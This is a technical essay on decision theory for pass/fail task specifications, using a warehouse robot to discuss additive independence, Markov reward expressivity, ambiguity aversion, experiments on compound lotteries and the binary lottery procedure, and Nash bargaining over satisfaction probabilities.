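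| What the engineer wants | Linked policy | Split policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both requirements (1 if both hold, otherwise 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| At least one (1 if either holds, otherwise 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| As many as possible (½ for each) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three engineers satisfy the four axioms, but p₁ and p₂ are enough only for the third. To see what the others need, let c be the utility of satisfying neither requirement. Let b₁ be the gain from satisfying only the first and b₂ the gain from satisfying only the second. Finally, let

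k = u(both) + u(neither) − u(first only) − u(second only).

Expected utility is then

U = c + b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + k · p₁₂,

where p₁₂ is the probability that the same trajectory satisfies both. The separate probabilities are enough exactly when k = 0, meaning that the linked and split policies are equally good. This condition is called additive independence. Despite its name, it doesn't follow from the independence axiom, which the first two engineers also satisfy. Fishburn proves a general version for outcomes with any number of components, provided that every combination of components is possible. If an expected utility represents the preference, it is a sum of one term per component exactly when any two 50–50 gambles that give each component the same probabilities are equally good.

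Fishburn doubts that this condition is always reasonable. His example compares two gambles on a person's income over two years. The first gives an even chance of $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both. The second guarantees one year at each income, with an even chance of either order. Each year's income has the same probabilities under both gambles, but he suspects many people would prefer the second. For those people, k is negative, as it is for the engineer who needs only one requirement to hold.

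For the engineer who needs both requirements met, c = b₁ = b₂ = 0 and k = 1, so U = p₁₂. This engineer has a single specification, "deliver and finish with enough charge", and the pass/fail theory applies to it directly. The separate probabilities only limit p₁₂. If both are 0.9, p₁₂ can range from 0.8, when the failures never coincide, to 0.9, when they always do. Multiplying them to get 0.81 is correct only if the two requirements are statistically independent.

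When the two requirements can't both hold, as with deliveries to two different bays at the same time, there are only three outcomes. No linked policy exists, and p₁ and p₂ are always enough to determine expected utility.

Engineers may be unable to rank "delivery only" against "charge only". Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, consider a similar case in which a robot bee pollinates a garden. The best result is to pollinate tulips and then another kind of flower, and the worst is to pollinate at most one of daisies and orchids. The owner can't compare the two results in between: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two kinds of flower without starting with tulips. One policy dominates another if, for every result, it is at least as likely to do that well or better, and for some result it is more likely. With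 only two results, this ranks policies by p.

The engineers' two requirements have four possible outcomes, but the rule compares only p₁₂, p₁ and p₂. The linked and split policies have the same p₁ and p₂, but p₁₂ is 0.5 for the linked policy and 0 for the split one, so the linked policy dominates. The rule therefore excludes the preferences of the engineer who needs only one requirement to hold, even though that engineer also ranks "both" highest and "neither" lowest. A stricter rule that also compared the probability of satisfying at least one requirement would leave these two policies unranked.

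### What reward functions can express

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe goals with a Markov reward function, which assigns a number to each step based only on the most recent transition. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward can represent a preference over finite histories if and only if the preference satisfies the four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom means that adding a transition t to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on t.

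The warehouse robot's requirement satisfies the fifth axiom. We can give a reward of 1 for entering the bay and 0 for every other transition. We then set the factor to 0 for entering the bay or the aisle, so later rewards don't count, and to 1 for every other transition. The total is 1 if the robot reaches the bay before the aisle and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is p.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a different condition, memorylessness, under which adding the same past to two futures never changes their ranking. The robot's requirement violates this condition because once the robot has entered the aisle, reaching the bay is no better than failing to reach it. Bowling and colleagues state that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom if the factor can be any non-negative number, but the robot's requirement is a counterexample. The equivalence holds only if the factor must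 be positive.

"Visit the bay, then the charger" violates the fifth axiom too. If the robot hasn't visited the bay, a history that goes to the charger is no better than one that does nothing. Adding a visit to the bay at the start of both makes the first a success and leaves the second a failure. No factor can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1. The usual remedy is to record past visits in the robot's state, so that the latest transition shows whether it has been to the bay. The preference satisfies the four axioms either way, since it ranks policies by p.

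Many goals that Markov rewards can't express are of this kind. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal, a Markov reward must make both actions optimal in every state, so a policy that mixes them is optimal too. The goal is easy to specify on trajectories, since each trajectory either keeps to one direction or doesn't.

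Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from a set of acceptable policies instead of a specification on trajectories. Such a set divides policies into two classes, which Abel and Ho describe as the good and the bad. The pass/fail premise divides trajectories into two classes and can still rank policies at every level of p. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can express certain sets of acceptable policies. In one of their examples, an acceptable policy must choose a particular action in a state that it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities, so no ranking of distributions over trajectories can separate them either.

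*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce. Under a temporal-logic formula, the value of a policy is its satisfaction probability p. Neither temporal logic nor Markov rewards can express everything that the other can. Temporal logic can express "always go in the same direction", which a Markov reward cannot. But in a warehouse with no randomness, a policy that follows a fixed route has p equal to 0 or 1, so a formula can sort such routes into only two ranks, while a Markov reward can rank three routes first, second and third.

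Other objectives violate the four axioms themselves. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising reward subject to a constraint can violate both continuity and independence. Under the earlier limit of 0.05 on accidents, the engineers prefer a policy with a 0.95 chance of success and a 0.05 chance of an accident to a certain safe stop. They also prefer the safe stop to a certain accident. But mixing any chance of the certain accident into the first policy breaks the limit, so no such mixture is better than the safe stop.

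A goal that calls for randomness for its own sake also violates the axioms. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. In a single round, no expected utility can do this either, because the value of a mixture is an average of the values of its actions and can't exceed the value of its best action.

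Penalties for variability are a less obvious case. Bowling and colleagues discuss an objective that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return, and trace the difficulty in their example to the fifth axiom. With a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so a penalty of weight c gives the score

p − c · p(1 − p).

When c = 1, this score is p², which ranks policies in the same order as p. When c = 2, a 0.25 chance of success scores −0.125 and certain failure scores 0, so an engineer who used this score would choose certain failure. The engineer would then violate independence, as the game designer did.

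## The premise of one known probability, and experiments that test it

The satisfaction probability p depends on both the policy and the system. So far the engineers have known the system, but in practice they may be unsure which model of it is right. Suppose a contractor may have waxed the warehouse floor overnight. The engineers can predict how the robot's wheels behave on a dry floor and on a waxed one, but they don't know whether the floor was waxed and consider the two cases equally likely.

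Policy F drives slowly and succeeds with probability 0.95 on either floor. Policy G drives faster. It always succeeds on a dry floor but succeeds with probability only 0.91 on a waxed one. The two-outcome theory can compare F and G only if G has a single satisfaction probability. The reduction of compound lotteries provides one by averaging over the two models:

½ × 0.91 + ½ × 1.00 = 0.955.

This is higher than 0.95, so G is better. But the ½ is the engineers' own judgement about the floor, unlike the known odds of the coin they tossed to choose between policies A and C. If w is the probability of wax, G succeeds with probability 1 − 0.09w. This exceeds 0.95 only when w is below 5/9, or about 0.56, so slightly more pessimism about the floor would reverse the choice.

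### Averaging a curved score over models

Suppose the engineers instead score each policy on each floor by 1 − (1 − p)² and average the scores. The score rises with p but is concave, so each equal increase in p adds less than the one before.

| Rule | Policy F | Policy G | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of p | 0.95 | 0.955 | G |
| Average of 1 − (1 − p)² | 0.9975 | 0.99595 | F |
| Lowest p on either floor | 0.95 | 0.91 | F |

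On a known floor, the curved score and p² both rank policies exactly as p does, as any increasing function of p would. With two possible floors, the curved score changes what the engineers choose. An engineer who averages p², which curves the other way, disagrees with them and picks G by 0.914 to 0.9025.

Averaging a curved score is an instance of the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. Economists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In this model the value of a policy is

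Σ μ(m) · φ(U(m)),

where μ(m) is the weight on model m, U(m) is the policy's expected utility if m is correct, and φ is an increasing function. A straight φ gives the same ranking as reduction. A concave φ penalises policies whose success depends on which model is right.

Asking an engineer to compare policies can reveal the shape of φ. U is scaled from 0 to 1, so that U(m) is p under model m, and φ is scaled so that φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. The engineer considers a policy that either always succeeds or always fails, and says how likely success must be for that policy to be as good as one with a known p of 0.5. An engineer who accepts reduction answers 0.5, while one who uses φ(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² answers 0.75. The answer reflects the engineer's preferences, as the utility of a safe stop does. There are still only two outcomes, but the probabilities between 0 and 1 now act as intermediate prizes.

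The choice of scale matters more here than it did with one model. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, point out that the smooth model's parameters for ambiguity aversion and utility scale enter only as a product, so choices can't separate them until someone fixes the scale. If φ(x) is −exp(−θx), violation has utility 0 and satisfaction has utility b, then the score on each floor is −exp(−θbp), which stays the same when b is doubled and θ is halved.

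Someone can also prefer F for a reason unrelated to ambiguity. If the robot gets two tries on the same floor, and the tries are independent given the floor, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)². The averages in the table, 0.9975 and 0.99595, are then ordinary satisfaction probabilities for the specification "succeed at least once in two tries", and reduction implies a preference for F. The same can happen with many runs. Suppose the engineers will tolerate at most seven failures in a hundred runs on the same floor. F meets that requirement with probability about 0.87. G is certain to meet it on a dry floor but has a probability of only 0.31 on a waxed one, so its overall probability is 0.66. The preference for F departs from reduction only if the engineers are considering a single run.

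### The worst case

Engineers who don't want to commit to a single weight for wax can use maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1989. It uses a set of weights and values each policy by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the engineers allow every weight on wax from 0 to 1, G is worth 0.91 and F is better. If they allow weights from 0.4 to 0.6, G's probability of success ranges from 0.946 to 0.964, and F is still better because 0.946 is below F's 0.95. If they allow only 0.45 to 0.55, G's lowest value is 0.9505, so G is better. F is better whenever the set includes a weight above 5/9.

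A variant called α-maxmin also includes the best case, giving weight α to the lowest value and 1 − α to the highest. If every weight on wax is allowed, G is worth 1 − 0.09α, so the engineers choose F when α is above 5/9. Setting α = ½ gives the same answer as treating the floors as equally likely.

Ambiguity aversion can make people prefer a coin toss between two policies to either policy alone. A policy H that reverses G would always succeed on a waxed floor and succeed with probability 0.91 on a dry one. A fair coin toss between G and H succeeds with probability 0.955 on either floor. Engineers who judge a policy by its worst floor prefer F to both G and H, but prefer the toss to F. The engineers with the curved score do too, because 1 − (1 − 0.955)² is 0.998. These preferences violate independence, which requires a mixture of two options worse than F to be worse than F as well.

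The conclusion depends on how the engineers combine the two uncertainties. If they work out the toss separately for each floor, the toss removes the ambiguity. If they treat the coin as landing first, they are left with either G or H, both worse than F. Under reduction, the order makes no difference.

### Reduction as a separate premise

The independence axiom compares mixtures by their final probabilities, so it combines two assumptions, compound independence and reduction. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) separates them, following work by Uzi Segal. Under compound independence, replacing one branch of a two-stage lottery with something better improves the whole lottery. Under reduction, the number of stages makes no difference if the final probabilities are the same. Someone can accept either assumption without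 the other.

An engineer who averages 1 − (1 − p)² over the two floors satisfies compound independence, since raising G's chance of success on the waxed floor always raises G's value. The engineer also ranks policies by p on any known floor, and violates only the assumption that a two-stage gamble is worth the same as a one-stage gamble with the same overall chance of success.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether a person might enjoy or dislike the mere act of taking a chance. On the last page of their book, they suggested that a theory that allowed for such feelings would have to abandon or change their rule for combining chances, and they expected the mathematics to be difficult. Paul Samuelson observed in 1952 that "only algebra, not human behavior" goes into defining the equivalent one-stage lottery. Whether people are indifferent between that lottery and the two-stage original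 is a question about behaviour, and experimenters have tested it in several ways.

### Paying people in chances of a prize

Experimenters have also put reduction to practical use. Many economic theories assume that people are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff, but people playing for money are often risk averse even when the sums are small. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith proposed paying them in lottery tickets instead. Each ticket adds the same amount to the chance of winning one fixed prize. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf independently proposed the method, now called the binary lottery procedure, and used it in a bargaining experiment in 1979.

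The procedure applies the affine claim directly, with winning and not winning the prize as the two outcomes. Anyone who maximises expected utility should therefore want the best chance of winning, whatever they think about money. Suppose each ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, and a coin toss yields either 72 tickets or 16. The toss gives a 44% chance of winning, so it should be as good as 44 tickets for certain and better than 38. The coin determines which of two probabilities applies, as the floor does for policy G, but everyone knows the coin's odds.

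The procedure requires only monotonicity and reduction, not the whole of expected utility. Under reduction, each option is equivalent to a single overall chance of winning, and under monotonicity, people choose the option with the highest chance. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, show that someone who weights probabilities will also maximise the number of tickets, provided the weighting applies to the overall chance of winning and rises with it. If participants turn down the option with the most tickets on average, this kind of weighting alone can't explain it, and they have violated monotonicity or reduction, or made a mistake.

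That paper also uses tickets to find out what people believe. A participant reports a probability that a ball drawn from a cage will be red, and a formula converts the report and the ball's colour into tickets. Reporting 30% earns 51 tickets if the ball is red and 91 if it is white, while reporting 50% earns 75 either way. For someone who thinks red has probability 0.3, the honest report gives an overall chance of winning of 0.3 × 51% + 0.7 × 91%, or 79%, compared with 75% for the safer report of 50%. If the payment were money instead of tickets, a moderately risk-averse person with the same belief would report 34%. In the experiment, paying in tickets moved reports in the direction the theory predicts.

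### Does the procedure work?

An early direct test found that paying people in lottery tickets did not make them risk neutral. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, a 1995 working paper published in a journal in 1999, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink paid one group in tickets and another in money. Both groups chose between lotteries and put values on them. The ticket group departed from risk neutrality significantly more than the money group, and the gap widened when participants had easy access to each option's expected value and a measure of its spread. If people had merely been unable to calculate the average number of tickets, that information should have helped. But it may also have drawn their attention to the spread, which does not affect the chance of winning.

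Evidence from auctions is more favourable but depends on the bidders' experience. *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* (Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut, 2008) pools three sets of experiments in which four people submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. In theory, risk-neutral bidders offer three quarters of what the item is worth to them, and risk aversion makes bids rise faster with value. For bidders who played for dollars, the excess over the risk-neutral bid grew by about 0.107 for each extra unit of value. It grew by 0.054 for newcomers who played for tickets, and by only 0.007 when bidders returned for a second series with tickets. But for people who had bid for dollars before switching to tickets, it grew by 0.110, apparently because they kept the habits they had formed.

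Cox and Oaxaca, in *Inducing risk-neutral preferences*, also analyse first-price auctions and conclude that ticket payments do not produce risk-neutral bidding. But reduction is difficult to test in auctions, because bidders have to guess what the others will do and may enjoy winning for its own sake.

Berg and colleagues also describe experiments from 1986 that avoid this problem by asking participants to choose between bets with the same average but different spreads. The experimenters converted points into chances of a prize by a curved formula, such as (points/2)², so that someone who wanted the best chance of the prize should seek risk in points, or avoid it if the formula curved the other way. Participants whose formula rewarded caution chose the low-spread bet most of the time, and much more often than those whose formula rewarded risk. Prasnikar (1993), in *Binary Lottery Payoffs*,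 likewise found that the method reliably produces the broad features of the intended attitudes, with considerable error. Prasnikar traced the systematic errors to participants who didn't know how to calculate the chance of winning a two-stage lottery.

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout then removed as many complications as they could in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2013), using a design that doesn't involve other players or assume the independence axiom. Participants were generally risk averse when they played for money, and paying them in tickets produced a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality. The shift also appeared when participants made several choices and the experimenters paid them for only one. The theory predicts a stronger result, that everyone who satisfies monotonicity and reduction should be exactly risk neutral in tickets.

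In *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, Oechssler and Sofianos (2019) tested the exact prediction with 119 participants in Heidelberg. Each token added one percentage point to the chance of winning €5. In one task, participants chose among four lotteries, each decided by a coin toss.

| Lottery | Overall chance of the prize | Tokens from the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38 either way |
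| 2 | 40% | 52 or 28 |
| 3 | 44% | 72 or 16 |
| 4 | 42% | 84 or none |

Everyone should choose lottery 3, but only 41 people (34%) did. Another 69 chose one of the two safer lotteries, and 9 chose the riskier one. The other task was a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier option, and participants should switch to the riskier option after the fourth row. Of the 110 people who switched at most once, 19 (17%) switched at the right place and 81 switched too late. Only 11 people made the right choice in both tasks.

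The penalties for a wrong choice were small. Choosing lottery 1 over lottery 3 reduced the chance of €5 by six percentage points, an average loss of 30 cents, and the first task counted for payment only half the time. But careless errors don't explain the pattern well, because lottery 4 was the least popular choice even though it was the mistake with the smallest loss, two percentage points. The participants seem to have treated tokens like money and avoided variation in them.

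Comparisons with money support this reading. Earlier studies at the same laboratory used the same ten-row list with money, and between 15% and 26% of participants were risk neutral. Oechssler and Sofianos found no significant difference between the pooled distribution of switching points in those studies and the distribution in their own (p = 0.33). They conclude that tokens neither helped nor harmed. The journal version, *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021), softens this conclusion slightly. It again finds that fewer than half of participants were risk neutral, but its statistical model of individual choices gives "modest evidence" of a slight move in the predicted direction.

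Oechssler and Sofianos mention two studies in which a different method worked better. Experimenters paid participants the average result of many draws, such as 50, instead of the result of one, and most participants then behaved much closer to risk neutrally. People who will receive something close to the average don't need reduction to see why a higher average is better. The difficulty seems to lie in treating a single gamble over chances as one overall chance.

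### Direct tests of reduction

A more direct approach is to offer people a two-stage lottery and its one-stage equivalent. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2013), in *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, did this with 209 students in Paris. Every bet was a pass/fail lottery that paid €50 or nothing. In the first study, 94 students stated how much guaranteed money each bet was worth to them. One version of each bet used a single urn with known contents. In another, someone would draw two balls from a larger urn to fill a second urn, and a ball from the second urn would decide the bet. The extra step doesn't change the chance of winning.

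Students valued the single-urn bet more than the two-urn bet. The average values were €37.74 and €34.72 at a winning probability of 11/12, €22.65 and €20.72 at ½, and €9.91 and €9.25 at 1/12. Between ½ and 11/12, each extra percentage point of winning probability added about 36 cents to the value of a single-urn bet. At that rate, the €3 gap at 11/12 is equivalent to a drop of about eight percentage points in winning probability.

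In another version, every possible second urn held balls of only one colour, so the first draw decided the bet. On average, students valued this version about as highly as the single urn, so having two stages was not enough by itself to lower the value. The loss of value came mainly from bets whose outcome was still uncertain after the first draw, as policy G's is on a waxed floor.

Harrison and colleagues question whether such experiments measure reduction. Abdellaoui and colleagues asked each student for many valuations and then paid for one task drawn at random, which is standard practice. Random payment turns the whole session into a compound lottery. A participant who doesn't reduce compound lotteries, or who violates independence, may answer a question differently than if it were the only one.

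Harrison and colleagues therefore compared two payment methods in their reduction experiment. Some participants made one choice and were paid its result, while others made 40 choices and were paid the result of one of them. The two-stage lotteries used "double or nothing". In one, a coin toss yields either $20 or $10, and the participant must then gamble the $10 for $20 or nothing, so the overall chance of $20 is ¾. The experimenters found violations of reduction among participants who made 40 choices but not among those who made one.

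The comparison suggests that part of the usual evidence against reduction comes from the payment method, but it doesn't establish that people obey reduction when they face only one choice. With one choice per person, the experimenters can't check whether any individual is consistent, so they have to compare people who may have different attitudes to risk. As they acknowledge, reliable comparisons of this kind can require very large samples, so moderate violations could go undetected.

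Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara (2025), in *Using eye-tracking to examine strategies for evaluating compound lotteries*, found that whether people treat a two-stage lottery like its one-stage equivalent also depends on what experimenters compare. They asked 73 people, nearly all undergraduates at an Indian university, to type in a value for each lottery in a series, and tracked where they looked. Replacing a two-stage lottery with its one-stage equivalent left its rank against another lottery unchanged in 78% of comparisons. But participants valued the two-stage lotteries at 2,457 on average and their equivalents at 2,318. The prizes were 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000.

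This difference is the opposite of the one in Paris, where the second stage lowered values. Its cause is uncertain, because the one-stage equivalents always came after the other lotteries and participants in the main experiment received a flat fee regardless of their answers. The two values were equal in 38% of pairs, while the two-stage lottery was valued higher in 35% and lower in 27%. Only 13 people showed a statistically significant difference between the two types of lottery. Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara observe the same division in earlier experiments, where tests based on consistent choices mostly supported reduction and tests based on stated values mostly rejected it. A ranking by p requires only consistent choices, so small differences in stated value don't matter if people prefer one bet to another whether or not the first has two stages.

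### When the probabilities are unknown

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between betting on two urns. One holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits these preferences, because red and black would each need a probability below ½, but the two must add up to 1.

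Abdellaoui and colleagues included a bet with unknown odds in their second study. One participant filled an urn with two balls drawn unseen from a bag containing an unknown mixture of red and black. Each of the 115 students in the study then chose which colour would win. Anyone who assigned a single probability to red could therefore expect at least an even chance of winning by choosing the colour they thought likelier. Yet only 30 valued the bet on this urn exactly as much as a bet with a known even chance.

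In 1961 the economist Howard Raiffa suggested tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, so that the bet wins with probability ½ whatever the urn contains. This is the same hedge as the coin toss between policies G and H. It removes the reason to pay extra for the known urn, but only for people who work out the chance of winning for each possible urn before combining those chances. Random payment in an experiment might unintentionally act as such a coin. *Randomize at your own Risk* describes an experiment with more than 400 people on how this form of payment affects observed ambiguity aversion.

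Some theories hold that people are averse to unknown odds because they imagine the unknown urn as a two-stage lottery, in which chance selects first the contents and then the ball, and fail to reduce the two stages to one. Yoram Halevy's 2007 experiment strongly supported this idea. Of the 23 people who valued two-stage and one-stage bets equally, 22 were also indifferent between known and unknown odds, compared with 6 of the other 119.

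Abdellaoui and colleagues found a looser connection. Of the 17 students who reduced all the compound bets, 4 still valued the unknown urn less than a known even chance, and none valued it more. All four were engineering students, who had the stronger mathematical training. Of the 30 students who were indifferent between known and unknown odds, 17 failed to reduce at least one compound bet. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016) likewise argue for two separate influences. In their experiment, a dislike of complicated lotteries helped to explain behaviour that economists usually attribute to a dislike of unknown odds.

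Dembo and colleagues use experimental data to test how well a single probability describes people's choices over a long series of decisions. Each of 154 participants repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid off in one of three possible states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. For each person, they calculate the fraction to which the budgets must shrink before the choices fit a theory, so a score of 1 means a perfect fit.

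| Theory | Participants with a score above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| Any rule that uses equal probabilities and always prefers better odds | 44.8% |
| α-maxmin | 39.6% |
| Any rule of a broad class that allows several probabilities | 68.2% |

The broad class in the last row includes both the maxmin and the smooth models, so its flexibility should produce some high scores. In a direct comparison, a rule with one set of probabilities was the better fit for 44.8% of participants, and α-maxmin was the better fit for 42.9%. The best-fitting values of α were mostly just above ½, which suggests mild ambiguity aversion. Expected utility described these choices about as well as those in an otherwise identical experiment with known odds. The main difference when the odds were unknown was an additional group of people whose choices fitted several probabilities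 better than one.

### Mistakes or reasons

Monotonicity and reduction together describe behaviour poorly. Most participants in Heidelberg turned down the option with the best chance of the only prize. The evidence on reduction alone is less consistent, since the direction and size of the effect depend on the payment method and on whether people choose between options or state values for them. A stable preference for fewer stages would probably produce a more regular pattern.

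Confusion explains some of the departures from reduction. Prasnikar found that some participants couldn't combine the odds, and the auction results improved with practice. But training in mathematics made little difference in Paris, where 11 of 75 engineering students (15%) and 6 of 40 other students (15%) valued all the equivalent bets equally. That test is strict, because a difference of one euro in any of four valuations counts as a failure, and careful people make errors of that size. Even so, the results provide no evidence that students who were better at the arithmetic came closer to reduction.

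Whether reduction is a good rule is a separate question that depends on where the odds come from. Suppose the engineers will send the robot to one of a hundred warehouses, chosen at random. One policy always succeeds in 74 of them and always fails in the other 26. Another succeeds half the time in every warehouse. An engineer who averages 1 − (1 − p)² prefers the second policy, by 0.75 to 0.74, and so gives up 24 percentage points of success for no obvious benefit. The benefit might be relief from suspense, the kind of feeling von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind, but then the engineer cares about something besides whether the robot succeeds.

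The engineers have no such count of warehouses for the floor, so the ½ is a judgement. An equally careful colleague might put the probability of wax at 0.6, which would make F better. Choosing F protects the engineers if they have misjudged that probability, but it can mean giving up too much. If G succeeded with probability 0.949 on a waxed floor and 1.00 on a dry one, engineers who looked only at the worst floor would still choose F, giving up a gain of 0.05 on the dry floor to avoid a loss of 0.001 on the waxed one.

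Abdellaoui and colleagues argue that, given their results, someone can consider it irrational to fail to combine known odds without having to consider aversion to unknown odds irrational too. That would not be possible if the aversion were always a failure to combine known odds. The four engineering students show that people can reduce lotteries with known odds and still be averse to unknown odds. The smooth model of 2005 also allows this, because ambiguity aversion in that model doesn't depend on a failure to reduce such lotteries. An engineer with both attitudes accepts reduction for coins and wheel slip but not for doubts about the model. For that engineer, expected utility is a positive affine function of p on each floor, and F can still be better than G.

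## What the affine scale allows when several people's requirements are combined

Suppose a grocer and a pharmacist share the warehouse robot. Each needs a pallet by noon and cares only about their own. By the two-outcome argument, their expected utilities are

U₁ = a₁ + b₁p₁ and U₂ = a₂ + b₂p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that the grocer's pallet arrives on time, p₂ is the same for the pharmacist, and b₁ and b₂ are positive.

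Some questions about the two people can be answered from their rankings alone. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives each agent its own temporal specification, bases the agent's payoff on its satisfaction probability p, and looks for equilibria. Replacing one agent's p with 100p or √p leaves these equilibria unchanged, since a deviation that raises p also raises 100p and √p. But a planner who controls the robot for both people has to trade one person's probability against the other's.

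### Adding the utilities

The engineers have two policies for the shared robot. Policy J favours the grocer, with p₁ = 1.0 and p₂ = 0.2. Policy K favours the pharmacist, with p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.8. They can reach any pair on the line p₁ + p₂ = 1.2 from (1.0, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.8) by choosing between J and K at random.

If the planner gives the two people weights w₁ and w₂, the weighted sum of their utilities is

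w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ = constant + w₁b₁p₁ + w₂b₂p₂.

The constants a₁ and a₂ don't affect the comparison, but b₁ and b₂ do. Along the line, p₂ falls by as much as p₁ rises. J is therefore best if w₁b₁ exceeds w₂b₂, K is best if w₂b₂ exceeds w₁b₁, and all mixtures tie if the two products are equal. With equal weights and both utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, they tie. Changing only the grocer's scale to run from 0 to 100 makes J best, although nobody's preferences have changed.

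A compromise policy can remain optimal under some changes of scale. In an example from *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008), one action reaches only goal 1, with probability 0.6, another reaches only goal 2, with probability 0.8, and a compromise action reaches each goal with probability 0.5. The compromise has the largest weighted sum as long as the weight on goal 2 is between 0.2 and 1.67 times the weight on goal 1. Changing one person's unit can move the ratio outside that range. The paper's method avoids the need to choose weights by approximating the Pareto curve, the set of probability pairs where neither probability can rise without the other falling.

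Kwiatkowska and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the largest sum of satisfaction probabilities, which in effect sets w₁b₁ equal to w₂b₂. This sum is the expected number of satisfied requirements. Maximising it makes sense if one person's success matters as much as another's, but neither person's preferences imply that judgement. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply it either, because the theorem derives the weights from an overall ranking that someone must already have.

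### Bargaining over gains

In 1950 John Nash proposed a solution that needs no weights. It compares each agreement with a fallback, the result if the bargainers fail to agree. Suppose that without an agreement the robot runs an old policy that gives each person a probability of 0.2. Nash's solution is the feasible pair that maximises the product of the two gains in utility over the fallback:

[U₁(p₁) − U₁(0.2)] × [U₂(p₂) − U₂(0.2)] = b₁b₂(p₁ − 0.2)(p₂ − 0.2).

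Subtracting the fallback removes a₁ and a₂, and b₁b₂ multiplies every product by the same positive number, so none of the four constants affects which pair is best. On the line, p₂ = 1.2 − p₁, so we maximise (p₁ − 0.2)(1.0 − p₁). The maximum is at p₁ = 0.6, which gives the pair (0.6, 0.6). The engineers achieve this pair by running J with probability 1/3 and K with probability 2/3.

Nash derived the product from four conditions, which are set out in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982). A positive affine change of either person's scale must not change the agreement. No other feasible agreement may be better for one person and at least as good for the other. If the feasible set and the fallback are symmetric between the two people, both people must gain equally. Finally, removing options that were not chosen must not change the agreement.

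These conditions give the answer in the example without calculus. Measured from the fallback, the gains add up to 0.8 and run from (0.8, 0) to (0.2, 0.6). If the line continued to (0, 0.8), the problem would be symmetric, and the solution would be (0.4, 0.4). Removing the extra stretch, from (0.2, 0.6) to (0, 0.8), leaves (0.4, 0.4) available, so it remains the solution. These gains correspond to probabilities of (0.6, 0.6).

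The product can't be the group's expected utility. It is 0 for J, 0.12 for K and 0.16 for the best mixture of the two. Independence requires a mixture to be no better than the better of its components, so a group that ranks policies by the product violates independence even though each member satisfies it. A weighted sum satisfies independence, but someone has to choose the weights.

### What a curved scale does to the bargain

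Suppose the grocer reports √p₁ instead of p₁. The grocer's ranking is unchanged, but the product becomes (√p₁ − √0.2)(1.0 − p₁), which is largest at p₁ = 5/9. The agreement moves to about (0.556, 0.644), and the grocer loses more than four percentage points.

Nash's theorem does not rule out √p₁, even though it is the wrong scale. The theorem requires a convex feasible set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If each person can accept a lower probability than a policy offers, the set remains convex when we replace p₁ with √p₁.

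Squaring the grocer's probability breaks convexity. With p₁² as the grocer's score, J is at (1.00, 0.20) and K is at (0.16, 0.80), and their midpoint is (0.58, 0.50). A fair coin toss between J and K gives the grocer a probability of 0.7, which scores only 0.49. No policy gives the grocer a score of 0.58 while leaving the pharmacist 0.50, so the set is not convex and the theorem doesn't apply. Maximising the product anyway would give probabilities of about (0.686, 0.514).

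Requiring a rule that ignores scales altogether doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two people can divide a total probability of 1 in any way, or waste some of it, and both get 0 if they disagree. We record one person's probability g as √g and the other's probability h as 1 − √(1 − h). Each score increases from 0 to 1 as the probability does, and the scores add up to at most 1 exactly when g + h is at most 1. The set of possible scores is therefore unchanged, but an equal split now appears as (0.71, 0.29). A rule that uses only this set and the disagreement scores must choose the same pair of numbers before and after the change, and that pair represents the same agreement only if one person gets everything or both get nothing.

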